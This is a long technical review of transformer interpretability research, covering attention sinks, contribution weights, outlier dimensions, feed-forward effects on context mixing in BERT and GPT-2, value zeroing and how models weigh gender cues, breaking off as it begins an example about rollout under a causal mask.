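Large decoders give much of their attention to the first token regardless of its meaning, and a token that draws attention this way is called an attention sink. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, 85% to 100% of heads give the first token at least 30% of their attention on average.

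Many models place a marker before the text as the first token. Under a causal mask, the vector at the first position depends only on the token there, so the marker's vector in any given layer is the same for every text and carries no information about what follows. Only how much weight it receives from later tokens depends on the text. Attention to the marker therefore moves no content from the text, although an attention map with most of its weight there may look like heavy use of context.

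A common explanation starts from the softmax, which forces each head's weights to add up to one. A head that finds nothing relevant still has to put its weight somewhere, and a token with a very short value vector is a harmless place for it. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *SinkRouter*, found that the marker's value vectors are close to zero in length throughout the layers of the models they examined, while those of other tokens are much longer. If a head gives the marker a weight of at least $1-\delta$, and the marker's value vector has length at most $\varepsilon$, then the head's output satisfies

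$$\|u\| \le \varepsilon + \delta V_{\max},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest other value vector.

This limit is loose at the attention weights that matter in practice. Liu and colleagues call a head sink-dominated when the marker receives more than 65% of its attention, and at that threshold the limit still allows an output 35% as long as the longest value vector. Measured outputs are more informative than the limit. In most layers of the model they analyzed, heads with over 70% of their attention on the marker added much shorter vectors to the residual stream than heads with under 30%. Their vectors were also less aligned with the layer's total attention output.

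Liu and colleagues then used a test that takes little compute to predict which groups of heads would be sink-dominated, and replaced those groups' outputs with zero. With the test set to skip about 60% of heads, accuracy on long-text tasks stayed competitive with the full model, and generation became up to twice as fast. Much of the attention in such models can evidently be removed with little loss of accuracy, at least on those tasks.

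In the tests on Llama 3.1, information from earlier tokens still mattered up to about mid-depth, though attention weights alone might suggest that mixing stops altogether. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use the spread of the weights to divide a decoder into broad mixing in roughly the first 20% of its layers, very limited mixing up to about 85%, and local, selective attention at the end. Both findings can be true because the spread of the weights doesn't measure the amount of mixing. A head that gives 70% of its weight to the marker and 30% to a single relevant word has a narrow focus, but it may move exactly the information required.

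### Contribution weights

Vector length corrects for short value vectors but ignores direction. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure how far each token's part points along attention's output. With $\tilde{v}_j$ for token $j$'s value vector after the output matrix and $o_i$ for the output at position $i$, the contribution weight is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\, \alpha_{ij}\tilde{v}_j\rangle}{\|o_i\|^2} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\|\tilde{v}_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\,\cos(o_i, \tilde{v}_j).$$

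The angle brackets denote a dot product. The contribution weights for one output add up to one, but a token's weight is negative if its part has a negative dot product with the output.

Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the first token and 20% to another, and their transformed values lie on one line at −0.05 and 1. Multiplied by their attention weights, the values become −0.04 and 0.20, which add up to an output of 0.16. The first token's share is 80% by attention and 17% by vector length, but its contribution weight is −25% and the other token's is 125%.

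Real value vectors only partly oppose each other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's value vector has an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 with those of later tokens, while the later tokens average about +0.2 with one another. Attention alone explains only 8% of the variation in the first token's contribution weights, while length and direction together explain 73%. For later tokens, attention and direction together explain 83%, and attention and length explain 58%. The measure is defined using all three factors, so these percentages describe how it behaves.

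Cunningham and Muça Cirone also tested the measure on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They set the value vectors of selected tokens to zero and recorded the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Removing the tokens with the largest contribution weights raised perplexity more than removing those ranked highest by attention or vector length, and removing the tokens with the smallest contribution weights raised it less than removing those ranked lowest by the other measures. They excluded sink tokens from this comparison because removing them disproportionately harms the other measures' results. The contribution weights cover only attention's output, so they don't show how large that output is relative to the residual.

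In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, they shrank the first token's value vector toward zero in layers 2 to 30, and perplexity rose steadily. They conclude that the sink actively suppresses information by cancelling the small contributions that accumulate when a head gives a little weight to many tokens.

This seems to conflict with *SinkRouter*, where setting whole heads to zero did little harm, but the interventions differ. Removing only the first token's value leaves those small contributions with nothing to cancel them, while removing the head's entire output removes both. The two studies also used different measures, perplexity in one and mostly task accuracy in the other.

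### Very long residual vectors

The first token's value vectors are short, but its residual vector is very long. In the models Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues studied, the residual vector's length grows by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, typically within the first few layers. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced this growth to one or two early blocks that add extreme values to a few entries of the vector. The residual connection carries these values through most of the model, until late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward network in layer 2 adds the extreme values, and the one in layer 31, the second to last layer, removes them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise reports that the extreme values emerge in a single layer.

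The great length of the first token's residual vector does not give that token a large influence on later ones. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) notes that very large residual lengths have a limited direct role in what attention and feed-forward layers compute, because these layers receive the normalized vector in a pre-LN model. After normalization, the few extreme entries dominate and nearly everything else about the vector is lost.

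The first token can distort averages over positions more. Suppose 99 of 100 tokens have residual vectors of length 10, the first has one of length 10,000, and attention adds a vector of length 2 at every position. The added vector's relative length is 20% at the ordinary positions, and the mean of all 100 ratios is 19.8%. Dividing the average attention length by the average residual length gives only 1.8%. A plot of average residual length may also mainly reflect the first token. The figures for Llama 3.1 70B are means of ratios, so they should avoid most of this distortion.

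Statistics that treat a text's vectors as one matrix have the same problem. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that the matrix's largest squared singular value, which measures how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along the matrix's main direction, is at least the squared length of the first token's vector. In the example, the first token's vector accounts for over 99.99% of that total, so the text would appear to vary in only one direction, however varied the other 99 vectors were.

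### Why the first token becomes a sink

In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) trace attention sinks to the causal mask. The first token can attend only to itself, which they call self-concentration. Its attention output is therefore its own value vector, which they call value non-mixing, whereas every later token can receive a mixture.

To test the idea, they took ordinary texts with no beginning marker, forced the 16th token to attend only to itself, and counted the heads, across all layers, in which that token became a sink.

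| Model | Normal attention | Forced to attend to itself |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.7% | 84.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.0% | 50.9% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.7% | 15.1% |

Changing the position code of the first token's key had little effect on sinks in most models and did not remove them in any. The effect may have been weak in Mistral because its sinks seem to depend mostly on the marker and little on the position. Without the marker, the first token is a sink in only 3% of Mistral's heads.

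Texts made of one repeated token separate the two conditions, because attention spreads over many positions but all the value vectors are the same, so mixing them changes nothing. In Llama-3.2-3B, extreme activations appeared at every position. When Kiya and colleagues inserted a different token, the activations subsided at the positions after it. Three of the five models behaved this way consistently, while in Mistral and Pythia the effect was weaker and depended on the tokens.

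*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar explanation and traces the later steps in Llama-2-7B. Averaging makes attention outputs more alike, so the first token's unaveraged output stands out. It strongly activates a few feed-forward neurons, which write extreme values into a few entries of the residual stream. After normalization, the first token's key points in a nearly fixed direction that matches the queries of many heads. When Li and colleagues increased how far another token's attention output differed from the average, that token became a sink. Multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not make the token a sink, so the output's length alone is not the trigger.

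Researchers disagree about whether the extreme activations are necessary for attention sinks. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first feed-forward layer's output at the first token of Llama 3 8B, and both the extreme activations and the sinks disappeared. Sun and colleagues found that a different arrangement of normalization can suppress the activations while sinks remain. They attribute sinks mainly to the dimension of the attention heads and the lengths of the training texts. The findings are compatible if Llama relies on extreme activations to form sinks but a model with another design can form sinks without them.

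How to read a contribution map depends on which explanation is right. If sinks only absorb unused attention, an analyst can leave the first token out, but shouldn't then rescale the other contributions to add up to one, because that would make a nearly idle head look as active as any other. If sinks cancel other contributions, the first token has to stay in, with its sign. The context-mixing ratio accounts for this cancellation, but a map that shows the length of each contribution separately does not.

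Sun and colleagues describe the first token's normalized vector as nearly constant, so that it works like a model parameter. On that reading, its contribution is more like a bias than like context, although its weight still varies with the text. If value non-mixing produces sinks, they can also occur later in a text, for example in a run of repeated tokens, so leaving out the first position will not remove them all. Cunningham and Muça Cirone therefore identified sinks by their vectors, counting any token whose cosine similarity with the beginning marker exceeded 0.95.

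## Feed-forward blocks compared in BERT and GPT-2

The context-mixing ratio covers only the attention block, but each layer also has a feed-forward network, which in GPT-2 has about twice as many parameters as attention. This network processes each position separately, but it can still change how much of a vector comes from other tokens, because attention has already mixed their contributions into the network's input.

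Suppose a feed-forward network has two hidden units, the numbers between its two matrices. The token itself contributes (−3, 1) to these units and the other tokens contribute (1, 2), which is 41% of the two contributions' combined length. The units receive the sum, (−2, 3). ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, sets the first unit to zero and leaves the second unchanged. The token now contributes 1 and the other tokens 2, so the other tokens' share has risen to 67%, although nothing has moved between positions.

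The two matrices can also change the shares by stretching some directions more than others. But they are linear, so one can apply them to each part separately. The activation function is harder to split, because applying it to a sum gives a different result from applying it to each part and adding the results.

### Splitting the activation

In their feed-forward study, posted in February 2023 and revised in April 2024, Kobayashi and colleagues solved this problem with integrated gradients, a general method for dividing a function's output among its inputs. The method raises all inputs from zero to their actual values along a straight line and credits each input with the change in output that it causes.

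Let $x_j$ be token $j$'s contribution to one hidden unit, $s$ the sum of all contributions and $g$ the activation function. The unit responds only to the sum, so at any point on the line it is equally sensitive to every part. Token $j$ therefore receives

$$\mathrm{IG}_j = x_j\int_0^1 g'(ts)\,dt = x_j\,\frac{g(s)-g(0)}{s} = x_j\,\frac{g(s)}{s}.$$

The last step requires $g(0)=0$, which holds for ReLU and for GELU, the smoother activation function used in BERT and GPT-2. The parts add up exactly to $g(s)$. For GELU, the factor $g(s)/s$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $s$, so a unit with $s=2$ keeps 98% of every part and a unit with $s=-2$ keeps 2%. Multiplying the resulting vectors by the second matrix gives each token's part of the feed-forward output, whose length is the token's contribution.

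Other splits are possible, including one based on the activation's tangent line. Integrated gradients also multiply all parts at a unit by the same factor, which hides some interactions. If the context contributes 3 to a ReLU unit and the token itself −1, the method assigns them 3 and −1. But without the context, the unit would be off and the token's −1 would have no effect.

Llama and Qwen need a longer formula because their feed-forward layers multiply two projections of the input, giving $g(s)\,r$ at each unit. If token $j$ contributes $x_j$ to $s$ and $z_j$ to $r$, the same straight line gives

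$$\mathrm{IG}_j = x_j\,r\,\frac{g(s)-\bar g}{s} + z_j\,\bar g, \qquad \bar g = \int_0^1 g(ts)\,dt.$$

These parts also add up to the unit's output, but a token's share now depends on both projections.

The method needs a separate vector for every pair of tokens, so the amount of data grows quickly with text length. BERT-base has 3,072 hidden units per position, so a text of 122 tokens produces about 46 million numbers in each layer. Llama 3 8B has 14,336 units, so a text of 1,000 tokens produces about 7 billion per layer, even though the causal mask removes half the pairs. Kobayashi and colleagues left Mistral and Mixtral, which have billions of parameters, for future work.

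### Adding one component at a time

To separate the effects of the components, Kobayashi and colleagues calculated a contribution map at four points in each layer, with one entry for every pair of tokens. They started with the attention block, whose exact decomposition they had published in 2021, and added one component at a time in the order they appear in the model.

| Calculation includes | BERT (post-LN) | GPT-2 (pre-LN) |
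|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Attention block | Attention block |
| One more component | Feed-forward network | Normalization |
| Two more | Residual connection | Feed-forward network |
| Three more | Normalization | Residual connection |

The map that ends at the feed-forward network describes only that network's output. The next step in the calculation adds the residual connection, which carries the vector that bypasses the network.

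They then compared the maps before and after each component by calculating Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$ across all entries of the two maps and averaging $1-\rho$ over the texts. This change score is 0 if the component leaves the order of the contributions unchanged, 1 if the two orders are unrelated and 2 if it reverses the order.

The score depends only on order, so it doesn't measure whether mixing rises or falls. A component could reduce the context's share from 40% to 10% and still score zero. The scores therefore can't replace the missing mixing ratios for decoders.

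The experiments covered 11 masked models and two decoders. The masked models were BERT in six sizes, three copies of BERT-base with different random seeds, and two sizes of RoBERTa. The decoders were GPT-2 with 117 million parameters and OPT with 125 million, both small by current standards. The texts were the Wikipedia passages from the 2021 study and 872 sentences from SST-2, a collection of film reviews. For the masked models, Kobayashi and colleagues hid 12% of the tokens, as in BERT's training.

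The table gives the change scores on Wikipedia, averaged over layers.

| Component | BERT-base | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Normalization | 0.27 | 0.38 |

Kobayashi and colleagues consider these averages similar across the two models. The normalization figures aren't strictly comparable, because BERT normalizes after the feed-forward network and GPT-2 normalizes before it.

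GPT-2's score of 0.38 presumably excludes the entries that the causal mask sets to zero, which make up nearly half of each map before and after every component. Including them could have distorted the comparison with BERT. The score for a long text could then not exceed about 0.29, which is below GPT-2's score, even if a component reversed the order of all other entries.

### Where BERT and GPT-2 differ

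Kobayashi and colleagues found two main differences between BERT and GPT-2. The effect of the residual connection differed, which they showed in layer-by-layer plots without giving averages. The feed-forward networks also changed the maps most at different depths: in layer 3 and layers 9 to 11 of BERT-base, and in the early layers of GPT-2. They noted that other research had also found early feed-forward networks influential in decoders, but they did not determine the cause of either difference.

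The comparison can't identify the cause, because BERT and GPT-2 differ in normalization position, training objective, attention mask and training data. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) would allow a better test, because it provides pairs of encoders and decoders trained on the same data with the same architecture and recipe. Applying the change score to these pairs would rule out normalization and data as causes, although the objective and mask would still vary together.

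The suite also includes models trained first on one objective and then on the other. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, an encoder with 400 million parameters outperformed a 1-billion-parameter decoder further trained on masked tokens. The original training evidently has lasting effects, and contribution maps could show whether it still affects the depth at which feed-forward networks are influential.

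A decoder may not need its early feed-forward networks, even though they have a large effect on GPT-2's early maps. Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained Llama-style models of up to 1.2 billion parameters from scratch. They removed the feed-forward networks from some layers and enlarged those in the others to keep the total parameter count the same. Models with the networks concentrated in the middle 70% of layers consistently beat the standard design on multiple tasks.

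Among models that kept feed-forward networks in 70% to 90% of layers, those that lacked them in the first layers did better on most tasks than those that lacked them in the last layers, at least in models with 12 and 24 layers. This is evidence about what a model can learn to do without, and a trained GPT-2 might still depend heavily on its early feed-forward networks. But it suggests that next-token prediction does not generally require these networks to be where they are in GPT-2.

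### Which token pairs the networks amplify

Kobayashi and colleagues also subtracted the map before the feed-forward network from the map after it, to find the token pairs whose contributions had grown. They rescaled both maps first, and excluded each token's contribution to itself. One author then sorted the 50 most amplified pairs in each layer into linguistic categories.

In the first layer of GPT-2, the feed-forward network amplified the contribution of "stud" to "ies" in "studies" and of "begin" to "ning" in "beginning". In BERT's first layer, it amplified the contribution of "week" to "night" in "weeknight" and of "soap" to "opera". The amplified pairs in later layers were more varied and included repeated words, such as "highway" in BERT and "route" in GPT-2. How often two words co-occur explains little of this, because co-occurrence frequency had a correlation of 0.06 to 0.14 with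 amplification in BERT-base, depending on the layer.

Research on larger language models supports the connection with word pieces. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that the vector of a word's last piece comes to resemble the vector of the complete word. Decoding the feed-forward outputs also recovered complete words, though less often than decoding the running vectors, so other components probably help. Another test split country names into two tokens and asked the model for their capitals while parts of it were disabled. The results again suggested that feed-forward networks are central to assembling the word. They could do this by amplifying the earlier piece's contribution, but the study did not measure contributions by token.

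The need for nonlinear processing also seems to depend on more than the current token. Balogh tried to predict where GPT-2 Medium needs the nonlinearity in its feed-forward networks. Predictions from the token's embedding alone scored 0.567, barely better than the 0.500 expected from guessing, while those from the rest of the vector scored as well as those from the whole vector. The rest of the vector isn't purely context, but the embedding's low score fits the formula for integrated gradients, in which the factor at each unit depends on the sum of all contributions.

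### How later components cancel the change

The next few steps undo much of the change that feed-forward networks make to the maps. Kobayashi and colleagues compared the map before the network with the maps after each of the network, the residual connection and the next normalization, which in GPT-2 belongs to the following layer. In both BERT and GPT-2, the difference from the original map first grew and then became small.

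Part of the reason is the residual connection. In most layers of BERT and GPT-2, the vector that bypasses the feed-forward network is more than twice as long as the network's output, so adding it brings the map closer to what it was before the block. This imbalance is weaker in layers 10 and 11 of BERT and in the early layers of GPT-2, where the feed-forward networks have relatively large effects.

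Normalization removes more of the feed-forward network's change to the map through its learned scale $\gamma$. The network's output has very large values in a few outlier dimensions, where $\gamma$ tends to be small. In layers where the network changed the map substantially, the correlation between $\gamma$ and the average size of the output in each dimension ranged from −0.45 to −0.78 in the BERT models and from −0.22 to −0.59 in GPT-2.

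Kobayashi and colleagues then recalculated the change scores without the 1% of dimensions that had the smallest values of $\gamma$, about eight of the 768 in these models.

| Feed-forward change score | BERT-base | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| All dimensions | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Without the 1% with the smallest $\gamma$ | 0.09 | 0.02 |

They suspected that the outlier dimensions act as "flags" for possible changes in context mixing, which normalization then mostly suppresses. A simpler explanation is that a few large values can determine a vector's length almost alone, because length depends on squared entries. In a vector with 760 entries of size 1 and eight of size 30, the eight account for about 90% of the squared length. If the next component barely uses those entries, most of GPT-2's score of 0.15 may come from values that have little effect on later computation.

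The recalculation can't distinguish between these explanations because it changed only the measurement, not the models. "Cancellation" also means something different in each model. BERT's normalization changes the residual stream itself, whereas GPT-2's shrinks the outliers only in the copy passed to the next component. GPT-2's residual stream keeps them at full size, so a later layer with a larger $\gamma$ in those dimensions could use them.

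### Outlier dimensions in larger models

No one seems to have published change scores for larger decoders, but outlier dimensions also occur in larger models. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports them in every transformer it examines. It counts a dimension as an outlier if its typical size in some layer is more than 15 times that layer's median, a threshold that selects at most 1% of dimensions in each model.

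Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found such dimensions in Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS. The values in these dimensions are large for nearly every token, whereas the extreme values that Sun and colleagues traced occur on a few tokens, such as the first. One dimension of Qwen3-235B has both kinds of value. As in GPT-2, the learned scale of the normalization is very small in these dimensions, for example 0.006 where the average is about 1.

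Qiu and colleagues explain the outliers as a way to control the size of the other entries. Under RMSNorm, one large entry makes all the others smaller. For example, a vector with 1,000 entries of size 1 and one entry of size 50 has a root mean square of 1.87, so normalization reduces the ordinary entries to 0.53. A learned scale of 0.006 then reduces the outlier to 0.16, so it contributes little itself.

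Their experiments, mostly on models with 2 billion parameters, support this explanation. They first gave attention a learned gate, which weakens attention sinks and the extreme values on single tokens but leaves the outlier dimensions in place. Limiting all values in the residual stream to 10 during training then raised the final loss, the model's prediction error, by 0.003. Adding a gate after normalization instead, which lets the model rescale its vectors directly, lowered the loss by 0.006 and reduced the largest value from 2,800 to 430.

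In a model of about 25 billion parameters, the learned scale for the main outlier dimension was as low as 0.004. With the gate after normalization, the scale furthest from 1 was 0.73. The outliers and the scales therefore both became less extreme once the model had another way to rescale its vectors, as expected if they work as a pair.

The decomposition behind contribution maps treats the normalization divisor as fixed and doesn't credit any token with making it larger. In a pre-LN model, each source token's contribution has its own divisor, so if a feed-forward network enlarges an outlier in one token's vector, that token passes less of its other content to later positions. The next map would show the smaller contribution but not that the feed-forward network caused it.

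Normalization can create outliers instead of shrinking them. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) found that outlier dimensions first appear at the normalization before the first attention mechanism in all the models it evaluated, and that the learned scale creates them. In LLaMA-13B, their number increases sharply at this step. No feed-forward network has run yet, so there is no feed-forward output to cancel. Later normalizations in such models may still follow the pattern in BERT and GPT-2.

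## Which of several grammatical cues BERT and GPT-2 draw on

The measures described so far split a vector into parts and compare them. Another method removes one token's contribution and measures how much the result changes. In 2024, researchers used this method to find which words BERT and GPT-2 draw on when several words in a text signal the same gender. BERT drew mostly on the earliest of these words and GPT-2 on the latest.

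### Value zeroing

Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023) introduced the method, called value zeroing, in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*. To measure how much token $i$ draws on token $j$ in one layer, they set token $j$'s value vector to zero in every head and recalculate the layer's output. With $\hat{x}_i$ for token $i$'s vector after the whole layer, and $\hat{x}_i^{\neg j}$ for the same vector without token $j$'s value, the score is the cosine distance

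$$C_{i,j} = 1 - \cos\big(\hat{x}_i,\ \hat{x}_i^{\neg j}\big).$$

The queries and keys stay the same, so the attention weights don't change. Removing the token from the layer's input would change those weights, so part of the measured effect would come from attention shifting to other tokens.

The residual connection also stays in place, and because it is part of both vectors, a long residual makes the scores small. In the two-dimensional example used for BERT, the other tokens contribute (0, 1) and the token itself contributes (4.5, 0), mostly through the residual. Removing the context changes the sum from (4.5, 1) to (4.5, 0), a cosine distance of 0.02. Without the residual, the sum would change from (0.5, 1) to (0.5, 0), a distance of 0.55.

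Value zeroing recalculates everything after attention, including the normalization and the feed-forward network, so it needs no rule for dividing nonlinear steps among tokens. But its scores don't add up to the whole output, and they exaggerate differences between tokens. If two tokens contribute vectors of length 2 and 1, at right angles to each other and to a much longer residual, their shares by length are 67% and 33%. Value zeroing gives 80% and 20%, because the cosine distance grows with the square of a small contribution. A contribution that points in the same direction as the rest of the output scores zero, however long it is.

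Mohebbi and colleagues criticized the context-mixing ratio because it counts the whole residual as the token's own, even though it contains context from earlier layers. But value zeroing as they used it doesn't measure the amount of mixing either, because they rescaled the scores in each sentence to add up to one. The rescaled scores show which tokens a layer draws on, but not how much it draws on them in total.

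They tested value zeroing on encoders, using sentences in which one word determines whether another should be singular or plural. They combined the scores across layers by rollout and compared them with the drop in the correct word's probability when they blanked out each token. The rank correlations were modest, at 0.26 for BERT and 0.31 for a fine-tuned version, but they were the highest among the methods compared. Kobayashi and colleagues' whole-block measure, combined in the same way, had correlations of −0.08 and −0.17.

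### Biographies with several cues

*How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi, 2024) applied value zeroing to Wikipedia biographies, which refer to the same person repeatedly. Each text contained two to six cues to the person's gender. The first two were the first and last name, and the others were pronouns and gendered nouns such as "actress". The models had to predict the last pronoun. For example, one biography introduces Ron Masak as an actor and refers to him as "He" in the next sentence, and the models had to predict a later "his". BERT's input was the whole text with the last pronoun hidden, while GPT-2's was only the words before it.

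Amirzadeh and colleagues tested the base-size versions of both models, as originally trained and after fine-tuning on 2,525 similar texts. During fine-tuning, only the scores for male and female pronouns counted toward the training error. The test set had 287 texts for each number of cues, or 1,435 in total. They analyzed only the texts for which the model predicted the right pronoun.

| | BERT | GPT-2 |
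|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before fine-tuning | 86.6% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 97.8% | 77.9% |
| Cues with the highest value-zeroing scores | Earliest | Latest |
| Where the preference appears | From the middle layers on | From the early layers on, strongest near the top |

BERT drew mainly on the first two cues before fine-tuning and mostly on the first afterwards. In GPT-2, the first cue had the lowest score, and fine-tuning made the last cue more important. When Amirzadeh and colleagues removed the last name and replaced the first name with "he" or "she", the pattern stayed much the same in both models, so BERT's preference was not specific to names.

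These scores are also shares that add up to one in each text, so the peak near the top of GPT-2 means the last cues provide a larger share of what those layers take from context. The layers may still take less from context overall. Squaring may also make the leading cue look more dominant than it is, though squaring alone wouldn't change the order.

For BERT, a norm-based analysis of attention agreed with value zeroing. Amirzadeh and colleagues had no implementation of that analysis for decoders, so they did not check GPT-2's scores in the same way. Raw attention weights and rollout showed no clear preference among the cues.

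### Effects on the prediction

A cue can change a vector without affecting the model's choice of pronoun. To test the effect on predictions, Amirzadeh and colleagues used a method they call value patching. They made a second version of each text with the opposite gender throughout, changing "Ron Masak" to "Amy Willinsky" and "actor" to "actress", for example. They ran the model on this version and saved its value vectors. Then they ran the original text again, replaced one token's value vector in one layer with the saved one, and recorded how far the probability of the correct pronoun fell.

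The results mostly agreed with the mixing scores. In BERT, replacing the first cue's value reduced the probability most, while in GPT-2 the later cues had more influence.

The exception was GPT-2 on texts with only two cues, the first and last name, where the first name mattered more. A last name doesn't normally indicate gender. Amirzadeh and colleagues report no such exception for value zeroing, which registers any change in the vector's direction, whether or not it relates to gender. A last name can therefore have a high mixing score even if it does little to help the model choose between "he" and "she".

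### Can the causal mask explain the difference?

GPT-2's causal mask lets information pass only from earlier cues to later ones. In the Ron Masak example, its vector for "He" can include information from "Ron" and "actor". The last cue's vector may therefore be the best place to find the person's gender, even if much of that information came from the name. In BERT, information can pass between cues in both directions, so the last cue doesn't have this advantage.

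This would explain why GPT-2 favours late cues, but not why BERT favours early ones. If every cue word in BERT can collect the same information, the mask alone doesn't explain why BERT favours the first.

Value patching can't show whether GPT-2's last cue matters in itself or mainly passes on information from earlier cues, because the second version of each text reverses every cue. In the middle layers, the saved vector for "She" may also contain information from "Amy" and "actress". It reflects "She" alone only in the first layer, before any mixing. Reversing only the last cue would show how much of the effect comes from the word itself. Blocking attention from later cues to earlier ones, while leaving the rest of the model unchanged, would test more directly whether the last cue passes on earlier information.

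The mask could also lower the first cue's score through its effect on the first token. In larger decoders, this token is often an attention sink with a very short value vector, probably because of the mask, and setting such a vector to zero changes little. Many of these biographies presumably open with the person's name, which makes the first cue the first token unless a marker precedes the text. Replacing the name with "he" or "she" doesn't rule this out, because the pronoun is then the first token. This effect can't be the full explanation, since the first name did influence GPT-2's predictions in the two-cue texts. Adding a neutral sentence before each biography would separate the first cue from the first position.

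Texts with conflicting pronouns provide better evidence that recent words matter in themselves. In *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024) introduced a person with one pronoun, added up to five sentences about somebody else with a different pronoun, and then asked for the pronoun of the person introduced first. The decoders they tested, from the OPT, Pythia and Llama 2 families, became steadily less accurate with more added sentences. With five, Llama-2-70B was right 37% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. MosaicBERT, an encoder with 137 million parameters, was right 87% of the time.

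Most of the decoders' errors repeated the other person's pronoun. Such errors should be less common if later pronouns only passed on earlier information. The encoders' success is harder to interpret, because the correct pronoun always came first in these texts. An encoder that favours the first cue, as BERT did in the biographies, could do well without tracking which pronoun belongs to which person. But that preference doesn't explain why encoders did worst with one distracting sentence and partly recovered with more.

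Gautam and colleagues suggest two causes for the gap. Encoders may use attention in both directions to connect the two mentions of a person, and next-token training may make decoders favour recent words. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because the encoders and decoders differ in both respects.

### Generated words in a speech model

Value zeroing also shows mixing among words that a decoder has already generated. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) examines Whisper, a speech recognition system whose encoder processes the audio and whose decoder writes the transcript. It uses 1,000 French recordings with words such as "livre" and "livres", which sound the same, so the correct spelling depends on another word, such as "les".

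Whisper's decoder could take this information from the audio or from the words it had already written. Value zeroing indicated that it relied mainly on the written word. When Mohebbi and colleagues silenced the cue in the audio, the model's confidence in the correct spelling hardly changed, but it dropped considerably when they replaced the written cue with an unknown token. Mixing among earlier output words can therefore strongly affect a decoder's prediction. But each spelling depended on only one cue, so the experiment couldn't test for a preference between early and late cues.

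### Evidence from newer models

The results for BERT and GPT-2 come from small models from 2018 and 2019, and no one appears to have repeated the biography experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026. The toolkit Inseq could be used for this, since it provides value zeroing for decoders.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, applied value zeroing to Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Averaged over five datasets, keeping the tokens with high scores preserved both models' output better than keeping tokens chosen by random scores. However, removing the high-scoring tokens changed the output more than the random baseline in only one of the two models. A repeat of the biography experiment should therefore test predictions as well as mixing scores.

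The closest recent study, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), tested ten decoders from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 families. The texts again introduced a person with one pronoun and sometimes added a sentence about somebody else with another. The researchers considered three rules that a model might follow: reuse the pronoun introduced for the person, repeat the most recent pronoun, or choose the one stereotypically associated with the person's occupation. In the six smaller models, they transferred selected parts of the residual stream from one text to another, checked whether the prediction changed as each rule implied, and found evidence of all three rules.

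A weighted combination of the rules predicted the models' probabilities for "he", "she" and "they" with a similarity of 0.915 to 0.995, where 1 is a perfect match. Leaving out recency alone lowered the similarity by at most 0.044, while leaving out both recency and stereotypes lowered it by up to 0.215. Recency seems to influence these models, but the other rules can mostly make up for leaving it out.

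The effect of recency also differs between models. When Trinley and colleagues disabled the attention heads they had identified as copying recent pronouns, accuracy rose in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B but fell in the other four models. In Qwen2.5-7B, disabling a single head raised accuracy from 46% to 90% on 50 examples.

Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, asked newer open models, including GPT-OSS 20B, to choose "he" or "she" for a person whose gender the text left open. When an earlier sentence contained a pronoun for somebody else, that pronoun's gender predicted the choice better than stereotypes or any other feature they tested. Simple repetition could not explain this dependence in 19% to 52% of cases, depending on the model. The texts had only one earlier pronoun, so the results don't show whether a later one would have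 had more influence.

Training for step-by-step reasoning may reduce such errors. Gautam (2026) compared six models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters with versions trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model. The reasoning versions did significantly better on all six datasets, which tested whether a model can tell whom a pronoun refers to and reuse the right pronoun for a person.

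## What happens when layers are multiplied together under a causal mask

Rollout, which multiplies the contribution matrices of all the layers, tends to favour the first tokens in a decoder. Every later token can draw on the first one, directly or through the tokens in between, but no other token can draw on the last one. Abnar and Zuidema expected the same bias in attention flow, a related method they introduced alongside rollout. They advised normalizing for how many tokens each position can attend to, but didn't try it.

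For its main test, "Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" trained a small model with GPT-2's design but without the causal mask. It compared each method's top-layer scores with the effect of blanking out each token. The rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for attention flow. Because the model had no mask, these figures don't show how well rollout or attention flow works with one.

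### Three tokens and two layers

Suppose a text has three tokens, and each spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. Each row below is a token being updated, and each column is a source token:

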